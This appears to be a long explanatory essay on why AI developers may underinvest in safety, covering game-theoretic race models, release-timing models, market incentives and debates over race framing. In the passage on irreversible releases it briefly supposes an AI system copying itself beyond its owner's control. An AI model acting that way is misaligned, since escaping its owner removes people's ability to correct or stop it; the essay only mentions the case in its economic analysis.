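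Under Samuelson's condition, whether safety research is underfunded depends on what the next dollar would achieve, so a small share of staff doesn't prove that it is. Even 3.4% could be too many if their work made no difference. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. With Gan's baseline assumptions, moving computing power from customers to safety, most of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Those gains would justify a lot of spending, but they depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

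### What companies already pay for

Companies now fund much of the safety research, which seems to contradict the argument. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers from those conferences since 2019, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. The companies also publish elsewhere.

This refutes the claim that free-riding leaves safety research with no private money, but Samuelson's condition doesn't imply that claim. In the five-developer example, one company willingly pays for the first project, and the group still ends up three projects short. Trout likewise expects AI companies to do too little safety research, because they pay large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. To refute the argument, one would have to show that the combined benefit of further research to everyone is less than its cost, or that companies fund it up to that point anyway.

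The totals also don't show what the money buys. A company could have a large safety budget and spend most of it on reliability, which its customers pay for, or on findings it never publishes. It can also change its priorities without consulting the outsiders who benefit. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president while its head of safety was leaving. The merger may bring safety researchers closer to the people who build the models, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the combined budget goes to safety.

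## The case that competition makes developers cut safety

A developer with no rivals would still skip precautions that mainly protect outsiders, as the imaginary firm with $500 billion to lose did. The argument from competition is that a developer with rivals will take even less care than it would choose for its own sake without them. Armstrong and colleagues modelled this mathematically in a 2013 paper that later modellers still build on or dispute.

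### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability c, meaning how good it is at building AI. Capability is a matter of luck: every value between 0 and μ is equally likely, and one team's value has no bearing on another's. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

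c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions cost a team nothing except speed.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team that goes from complete safety to none adds 1 to its score. That extra point seldom lets a weak team overtake a strong one if μ is 5, but it outweighs any difference in skill if μ is 0.1.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

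The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. A company has low enmity if it expects to do well in a world its competitor has made richer. A government has an enmity close to 1 if it expects a rival power to use AI to destroy it. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

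### Choosing safety without knowing who is ahead

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams face the same choice, so there should be a Nash equilibrium in which they all pick the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n.

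To find it, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. It now beats any rival that was ahead of it by less than ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI works with probability s and pays 1 if it does. Losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is s·e, so the team gains

(ε/μ) · s · e

It also loses something. In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to work, and this costs it

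ε/n

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, because otherwise the team would go on changing its safety level. This gives

s = μ / (e·n)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. If it is less than 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%.

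Extra teams raise the risk. Cutting safety improves a team's chances by the same ε/μ however many rivals it has, but a team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about how safe its AI would be if it won.

Competition can lead developers to cut safety without anyone planning it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which each team trims its precautions slightly, sees the others do the same, and trims again until no team gains from going further.

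### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Balancing the same gain and loss separately at each level of capability gives

s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more care, because they are likely to win anyway and would be spoiling their own prize. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and the better of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages two thirds. The winner's safety therefore averages one third, and the risk is 67%.

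If every team knows every capability, what matters is the leader's lead over the team in second place. Call the lead Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stays back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest that keeps it in front. If its lead is large enough, it chooses complete safety. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is one third. At full enmity, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the risk is again 67%. With five teams, the average lead shrinks to one sixth and the risk rises to 83%.

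The table gives the risk of disaster for several other cases, worked out from the formulas in the paper.

| μ | Enmity | Teams | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

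These percentages follow from invented assumptions, so they are not forecasts. They are useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk. Lower enmity always reduces it, and so does a higher μ, because developers have less reason to take risks that rarely change who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In every row, the risk is lowest, or equal lowest, when no team knows any of this. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to consider that it may be far ahead and would be taking risks for nothing. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by hurrying, because it probably won't win. Two teams that know they are almost level push each other to cut safety.

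When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak. Since the strongest team wins, this requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely when μ is large. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner takes big risks if the top two teams happen to be close in capability. This is why public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the last two rows and better in the two above them.

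*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), traces part of this result to an extreme assumption in the 2013 model, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In the draft's model, a higher score improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee a win, so a lucky research idea can beat a bigger budget. Rivals who learn where they stand may find that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and take more care. When small leads are not decisive, the second effect is often larger, and public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge. The 2013 finding is therefore weak support for keeping capabilities secret. Armstrong and colleagues themselves recommended secrecy only in some situations, and warned that it makes trust harder to build.

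Adding teams usually increases the risk, but the table contains an exception. With μ = 5, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In this case only weak teams take risks, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing existing teams would help only in very specific circumstances, and that the new teams would have to forget one another's capabilities. They generally advised encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI and to assist it instead.

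### Why these teams race

The model differs from the externality argument in more than the number of players, because its teams suffer the consequences of a disaster. The team that causes one gets zero, the worst payoff available. The model doesn't include the public, and nobody in it profits by pushing a danger onto others.

This is clearest at full enmity (e = 1), where a losing team gets zero whether the winner succeeds or destroys everything. A disaster therefore does the losers no further harm, yet the race is at its worst. Teams cut safety because each wants to win and can improve its chances only by risking a prize that it values itself. With two uninformed teams and μ = 1, each team's expected payoff is one quarter, whereas it would be one half if both chose complete safety. As in a prisoner's dilemma, though, either team could gain by breaking an agreement to do so.

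The racing teams themselves want this race stopped, so wanting it stopped doesn't require concern for outsiders. A developer's concern for its own survival would not be enough to end the race, since these teams already have that concern.

Enmity is easier to change than the word suggests because it depends on how developers value three outcomes. It is the gap between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose a developer values winning at 100, losing at 60 and a disaster at 0, which makes e equal to 0.4. If a law lowered the value of a disaster to −100, e would fall to 0.2. Making developers feel more of the harm they cause can therefore reduce enmity, unless they would already lose everything they have in a disaster. Trust and common aims reduce the numerator by making losing less painful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and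 sharing technologies and discoveries.

However, enmity doesn't explain all the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the formula gives two teams with μ = 1 a risk that approaches one third as enmity shrinks towards zero. A team that took more care would lose to a slightly weaker one, and weaker teams take less care, so even a team that hardly minds losing has a reason to stay in front. At exactly zero enmity, all the teams could choose complete safety and none would have a reason to change.

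### What the 2013 model leaves out

The model's largest omission is time, because each team sets its safety level once and then the race is over. A real company might learn from a near miss, or its leaders might become more careful as they got closer to something that frightened them. A team in the model also cannot stop in response to a rival stopping, so no team can set an example or punish a broken promise. Models in which rivals respond to one another over time can produce different results.

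The model's treatment of safety is also crude. In the model, all precautions slow a team down, although in practice some, such as better tests, may help it build a product that works. Only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues relax that last assumption by counting the loser's precautions towards the total as well. For plausible settings, they find that the danger grows as the loser's precautions matter more, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because each side free-rides on the other's precautions.

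In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues added the caution that their results can guide safer development if they hold in more realistic models. From about 2020, the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues developed evolutionary versions of the model, in which developers gradually copy whichever strategy, safe or unsafe, has been more successful.

### Racing when the prize is worth less than nothing

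In the 2013 model, every team is better off if somebody's AI works than if nobody builds one, or at least the teams never get to choose between the two. That choice is central to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work as well as people or better. Each firm in the 2026 model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

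When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to be catastrophic. At some critical number of firms, AGI becomes so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value even for the firm that succeeds, but the firms still race.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and that a catastrophe would cost every firm 200, including the builder. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the builder can expect 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25. If it is 40%, the builder can expect 60 − 80 = −20, and a firm with no rivals would stop. But if a rival will carry on regardless, a firm that loses the race can expect −80, so it does better by trying to win. The builder breaks even at a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, and additional firms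 can push the risk past that point because each firm then puts a bigger share of its resources into speed.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that stays out of the race suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article uses this to explain why some heads of AI companies warn about extinction while spending billions on the technology. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. Simpler explanations also fit the executives' behaviour. An executive may think the risk is real but small, or may trust their own company more than its competitors.

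Whether extra resources make AGI safer also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI closer. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer when it comes, because a firm with more resources can increase both speed and safety. A government that restricted access to chips in a market of two or three firms might therefore slow AGI down but make it more dangerous. Beyond the critical number, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the model also provides an argument for a cautious public project, which would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care.

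### Whether more rivals make it worse

Mattias Polborn, the third of those economists, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) describes a model in which every player ends up with a product and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player. A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival weakens its own product without making anybody safer. All the players therefore settle on the same level of restraint, which depends only on the player who wants to win most.

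Polborn illustrates the range of attitudes with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later settled on a maximum acceptable risk of roughly three in a million. In Polborn's terms, a person with Compton's first attitude puts no value on winning. Having one such person among the competitors does not restrain the others.

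A single developer in this model takes less risk than competitors would, because it wins whatever it does. Two competitors are the most reckless case, provided that each wants to win less than it fears a catastrophe. In a contest between equals, the gain from a small loosening of restraint is proportional to

(N − 1) / N²

where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. A small advantage is more likely to decide a contest between two than a contest among ten. The chance of winning at all also falls as players join, so each has a smaller expected prize to lose in a catastrophe, but the catastrophe itself is just as bad. If a small technical lead is almost certain to settle the contest, the players abandon restraint entirely, even if the prize is trivial compared with what they stand to lose.

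*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each set the share of their computing power that goes to capabilities research. In this model, adding labs makes every lab raise that share, provided that the danger from the whole industry doesn't depend on the number of labs. This happens because each lab counts only its own part of the danger that its speed creates, and that part shrinks as more labs join.

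The models' results differ because their assumptions do, and no experiment has settled which assumptions fit AI best. This matters for anyone who wants to use mergers as a safety policy. The models give a reason to expect a developer without rivals to take more care, but their results differ on whether reducing five companies to two would help. In Polborn's version, it would make matters worse.

### Releasing a product too early, or waiting for someone else to try

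A company can also cut safety by releasing a system before anyone knows whether it is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or test it first. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, it causes damage and the firm withdraws it. If it turns out to be safe, a firm that released early keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows, because it has already gathered users and their data.

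The following case uses their formulas. The chance that the technology is unsafe is 55%. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs that firm 1. Two firms that release together split the profit or the cost. Their systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and one period of testing always reveals which. An early release has an expected first-period value of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the firms would earn more together if both waited. The table shows each firm's expected profit over the two periods, depending on how much of the market an early firm keeps.

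| Early firm's share | Both wait | Both release early | Releases alone | Waits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| 70% | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.135 |
| 80% | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.090 |

At 80% this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms end up with 0.175 instead of 0.225. At 70% it is a trust dilemma, and each firm waits only if it trusts the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome here a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 60% each firm waits whatever the other does, so there is no race. The technology and its dangers are the same in all three rows, so the strength of the first-mover advantage alone determines which game the firms play.

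Firms are more likely to race when their technology is similar. If two systems share their flaws, one firm's product is probably safe whenever its rival's is. When both are safe, the firms have to compete for the market, which makes entering first more valuable. Choi and colleagues consider shared flaws realistic because many AI products derive from a few underlying models. They suggest public support for open models, to weaken first-mover advantages, and wider access to computing power and data, so that researchers can try different approaches.

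They also separate the race from the external cost more cleanly than the 2013 model does. A single firm releases its system at the right time for society if the law makes it pay for the right share of the damage, which is less than all of it because the firm doesn't collect all the benefits either. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the harm. With two firms, liability at that level makes their joint interest match society's, but competition can still lead both to release too early.

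The same model can produce the opposite mistake, in which both firms wait although both would earn more by releasing early. Suppose that the chance of danger is 60%, that tests catch only three quarters of unsafe systems, and that a firm that releases early alone keeps 60% of the market. If both firms release early, each can expect 0.10. If both wait, each can expect about 0.07, since they may still release something unsafe later without knowing it. If only one releases early, it can expect 0.04 and its rival 0.16, because the rival learns from the first release whether the system is dangerous without taking the risk itself. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

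This is free-riding on information, and it counteracts the race to the bottom. Choi and colleagues find that which effect is stronger depends largely on how dangerous the technology seems. If liability equals the profit from a safe product and both periods count equally, the race can occur when the chance of danger is a little over one half. At higher probabilities, the firms may wait longer than is good for them, and above about 73% neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. The delay caused by free-riding is bad for the firms, but society is better off when both wait, provided that a catastrophe would do enough damage to everyone else and later losses don't count for much more than early ones.

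The comparison assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but much less so for a system that has copied itself beyond its owner's control. Choi and colleagues note that a firm gains nothing from what it learns through an irreversible release, because it can no longer act on the information. They also leave out spending on safety, so their firms can wait for better evidence about a system but cannot make it safer.

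## The case that self-interest and competition can produce safety

In the race models, a developer that causes a disaster also suffers from it. Some writers think this is reason enough for developers to be careful. Others point out that companies compete for customers, investors and staff, many of whom prefer safe products.

### Developers would die too

Unlike a factory owner, who can live away from the smoke, an AI developer could not escape human extinction. One participant in *Stress externalities more in AI safety pitches*, a forum discussion, concluded that the comparison with pollution fails. A cigarette maker may sell cigarettes knowing roughly how many customers will get cancer, but someone who expected their AI to end humanity would not release it unless a rival forced them to.

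Matthew Barnett took the argument further in a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). Sharpe had written that everyone might privately think racing towards AGI is mad, but nobody wanted to be the first to urge caution. Barnett denied that developers face such a coordination problem. An unsafe system, he argued, would kill their engineers and investors along with everyone else, and the benefits of a safe one, such as higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would spread far beyond the company that built it. Developers therefore weigh much the same gains and losses as the public. If they build fast, it is because they think the risk is smaller than their critics do, or because they value growth more. A tax on developers would not settle that disagreement about facts and values.

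This argument requires only that developers face the same balance of gain and danger as everyone else, like a pilot flying with passengers, not that they bear all the harm. Suppose AI would improve everybody's life enough to justify a 2% risk of death. Everyone, including the developer, would want it built if the risk were 1%, and nobody would if it were 3%. But suppose success would also bring the developer wealth and power for which it would accept another 5 percentage points of risk. The developer would then build at any risk up to 7%, although everyone else's limit would still be 2%.

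Another participant in the forum discussion similarly argued that a purely selfish person might accept a 10% chance of death in return for a 90% chance of vast wealth and control over the future, but would refuse the gamble if they also cared about everyone else's death. Even someone who cares about humanity might go ahead. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace imagines a developer who sees a 1% chance that the next model is the dangerous one, and who values humanity's future less than ten times as much as their own career. Cancelling the project would protect 1% of that future, which the developer values at less than a tenth of their career. They would lose more than that by cancelling.

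Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, replied to Barnett that a developer with competitors counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors already create. A company whose models are months behind may sell access at a loss while its rivals earn margins of 50%, so falling behind can threaten its survival. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with AGI. Shulman notes that Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google's leaders with it. Developers therefore cut precautions little by little, as in the 2013 model.

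Suppose that two labs are equally likely to win, and that whichever wins has a 10% chance of causing extinction. One lab can raise its chance of winning to 55% by accepting a 12% risk, which raises the overall risk only from 10% to 11.1%. If its leaders value surviving as winners 1.5 times as much as surviving as losers, they will accept the extra risk. The other lab will then match them, which makes the odds even again and leaves the risk at 12%. The labs would keep raising the risk two percentage points at a time until it reached about a third, and neither would be more likely to win than at the start.

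Barnett accepted that competition speeds up development but doubted that it pushes companies far beyond the pace that would be best for everyone. Export controls and regulation slow them down, and the politicians responsible can take credit while the harm from the delay falls on the whole world. As a test, Barnett suggested looking at whether companies lobby for international limits, as they would if they wanted everyone to slow down but could not risk doing so alone. Barnett knew of none that did.

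At least one company has since called for such limits. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* American legislation to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and coordination with China on safety. By Barnett's test, his proposal suggests that the coordination problem is real. However, a leading company might also want rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind don't arrange a pause among themselves, given their wealth, talent and contacts. If they have hardly tried, they may not want one very much, which would support Barnett.

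An ordinary engineer has even less reason to stop. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an OpenAI researcher who believes the technology is lethal. If the researcher quit, OpenAI would carry on, and if OpenAI closed, Google would. The researcher also earns a six- or seven-figure salary by staying. This reasoning is a weaker excuse for a chief executive, who decides what thousands of other people work on.

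The supplement treats such incentives as part of the explanation but puts more weight on psychology. People get used to danger, overrate their own plans, and can state a belief without feeling how serious it is. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, whereas Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Musk said in 2025 that AI was coming whether he helped or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

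If this is right, Barnett is correct that much depends on what developers believe. That is not reassuring, because fear of death protects people only from dangers they recognise, and those who see the least danger are the most willing to build. Trout adds that more developers mean more chances for a fatal misjudgement, even if all are altruists. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a lethal system for a safe one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

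### Customers, insurers and investors

Most accidents with AI don't put the developer out of business, but they can cost it money. Unreliability keeps chatbots out of much high-stakes work in finance, for example, so Trout expects companies to spend heavily on making them more reliable.

Some customers already choose suppliers partly on safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that clients in finance and healthcare pressed the software company Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered its models more secure. But Kahn attributes Anthropic's success with businesses largely to better performance, especially at writing code.

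Bad publicity can be expensive too. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar products, found damage to the company's reputation in almost 90% of cases and legal liability in just over 10%. An error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The review could not count unreported failures, so it probably overstates how often failures harm the companies responsible. The Bard error hurt nobody, and investors may have worried less about the error than about Google falling behind, which would give the company a reason to hurry.

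Competition can even lead companies to spend more on safety than the results are worth. Suppose five companies have 60 million customers each, and a safety improvement costs $100 million to develop and is worth $1 to each customer. A company can earn only $60 million by charging for the improvement, so none develops it, although it would be worth $300 million to all their customers together. Now suppose customers compare products closely, so that a company that is ahead on safety takes $100 million of profit from its rivals, and one that is behind loses as much. All five then develop the improvement, spending $500 million on something worth $300 million.

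Trout's survey of the economic literature finds that companies tend to overinvest in safety when customers can easily switch between similar products. They tend to underinvest when customers can't judge safety or have no close substitute, when safety research has a large upfront cost, or when rivals can copy the results. The pressure to overinvest is much weaker when the victims are outsiders.

The companies that train the most powerful models may also feel less of this pressure than the companies that build products on those models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that use it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive all the benefit of its investment.

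Trout cites research by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that a firm may take too much care if a lawsuit is the most likely cause of its bankruptcy, and too little if poor profits are. Trout thinks the second case applies to AI start-ups that lose billions of dollars a year and depend on investors. Falling behind is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster.

Insurers gain from fewer accidents no matter which of their customers wins the market. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes and develops better safety technology. Several insurers now cover AI, though according to Trout they cover only small and medium-sized product failures.

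Investors care about harm to outsiders only if it might also hurt the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved told investors in their securities filings. The filings cover technical failures far more often than harms to society. Disclosure of those harms appears to catch up only where somebody can hold the company to account.

All these pressures depend on people being able to see which products are dangerous. Suppose that a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.01% chance. A customer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careless or careful, then sees it go ten years without a catastrophe. A careless developer would have a 90% chance of such a record and a careful one a 99.9% chance, so the customer should still think there is a 47.5% chance that the developer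 is careless, down only slightly from 50%. If the same percentages were rates of wrong answers, a thousand questions would be enough for the customer to tell which kind of developer it was.

An accident did provide that feedback to the American nuclear industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators realised that one careless plant could ruin them all. They set up an institute that inspects plants and grades their operators, and the industry's mutual insurer later began to use the institute's findings when setting premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, helped by a government regulator that could revoke licences. But the operators already had liability insurance before the accident, and it did not prevent the meltdown. They also survived to learn from the accident, which nobody could count on after an AI catastrophe.

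Safety tests can give some warning without an accident, but competition affects them too. Trout cites reports that leading companies have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after releasing a model.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a company can use competition to spread good practices. He calls this a race to the top, in which rivals copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers and reputation. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

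He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests in a market can benefit others without meaning to. A rival can copy a safety practice to help it hire good engineers, even if it doesn't care about safety. The comparison works best when recruits know what makes a practice useful. If they don't, a rival can attract them with something that merely looks responsible.

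The best-known example is the published safety framework, in which a company says what dangers it will test for and what precautions it will take as its models improve. Anthropic released the first one, its responsible scaling policy, in 2023. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the other companies followed within a few months. *Don’t rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Meta took 17 months. It also distinguishes pressuring companies to be safer from ensuring that none of them acts unsafely. In weakest-link problems, where safety depends on the least careful company, a practice that most companies adopt may not protect anyone much.

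Developers can also copy a framework more easily than they can follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary measures work over the long term.

The mechanism probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little to copy. Holding back a product is visible but expensive. Amodei said at the same event that Anthropic could arguably have released a chatbot before ChatGPT, but waited because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. He thinks the delay hurt the company commercially. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

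Amodei accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real" and offers his approach as a way to counteract it. He also admits that it works better for the company in the lead, although "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals' desire to catch up gives the leader's example more weight, but it also makes them hurry. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy. Checking whether the strategy has reduced the overall risk would require knowing how fast and how carefully the other companies would have moved without it.

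## The case that this framing misdescribes the problem

Amodei accepts that AI companies are in a race and wants to change what they compete on. Other critics deny that there is a race, or think economists' language hides what is at stake.

### Is there a race at all?

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), summarises a forthcoming law-review article about the supposed race between the United States and China. The space race had a clear end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson see no equivalent in AI, only a continuing build-up of abilities that gives the leader a temporary advantage. They think a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival or threatening to annihilate it, and that politicians who have that in mind should say so.

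They also argue that a lead in AI is hard to keep. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. It kept the method secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also train models on the answers of better models. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers did this with its models in more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Being first also does not secure the market, because a chatbot, unlike a telephone network, becomes hardly more useful to each user as others join.

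The 2013 race model assumes that only the first team to finish counts, which Arbel and Tokson deny. In the model's terms, they are saying that enmity is low. Suppose a developer values winning at 100, a disaster at 0 and losing at 90, because it would catch up within months. Enmity is then 0.1. With μ = 1, two teams that know nobody's capability now choose complete safety, whereas at full enmity they ran a 50% risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability, however, the risk falls only from 67% to 39%. Leaks also shrink the leader's lead, which reduces safety. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so leaks that halve both leave its safety unchanged.

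If rivals depend on copying the leader, a leader that slows down also slows them, so it loses less by pausing than people usually suppose. *America First*, an article in the newsletter mtslive, asks whether the United States could pace AI on its own, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Brookings puts China's best models several months or more behind. The United States may not be able to rely on that lead, since Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had reached frontier-level performance by that summer.

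A race doesn't need a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each earn more as their own AI advances and less as their rival's does, with no end point. When the risk of disaster is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. Shulman's point that falling months behind can threaten a company's survival also holds without a finish line. Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, argues that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set its rules. Britain eventually lost its lead in the industrial revolution, but by then it had spread its laws and institutions across much of the world.

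Arbel and Tokson themselves say that self-improving AI might give one developer a lasting lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival when its AI doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months, its lead grows by six months' worth of progress at the old pace. By then the rival has reached the same point and doubled its own speed, so the gap stops growing. The gap would keep growing only if each improvement made the next one come faster. They doubt this will happen, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks.

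Two months after that article, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research could outrun human control and asked the US government to help develop ways to slow it. If the signatories are right about the acceleration, the assumption that only the first team counts looks much more reasonable for automated AI research than for chatbots.

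### Talking a race into existence

In 2018, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known early case against describing AI development as a race. They argued that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to neglect safety and could help start a real race. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look threatening to the other.

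In a trust dilemma, talk of a race could be enough to make a developer cut corners. With the payoffs used to illustrate the dilemma, a developer that thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will be careful has an expected payoff of 2.4 from being careful and 2.2 from cutting corners. If talk of a race lowers that estimate to 40%, the expected payoffs fall to 1.6 and 1.8, and the developer cuts corners. In a prisoner's dilemma, the talk would not change its choice, because cutting corners is the better option whatever the rival does.

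American politics offers plenty of evidence that talk of an AI race helps people who want fewer rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a website, funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its submission on the government's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. The government called the resulting plan "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has since said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

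Chinese policy looks different. According to Transformer, China's main blueprint for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore paths to general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies say they want AGI, but their companies invest far less than their American rivals. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

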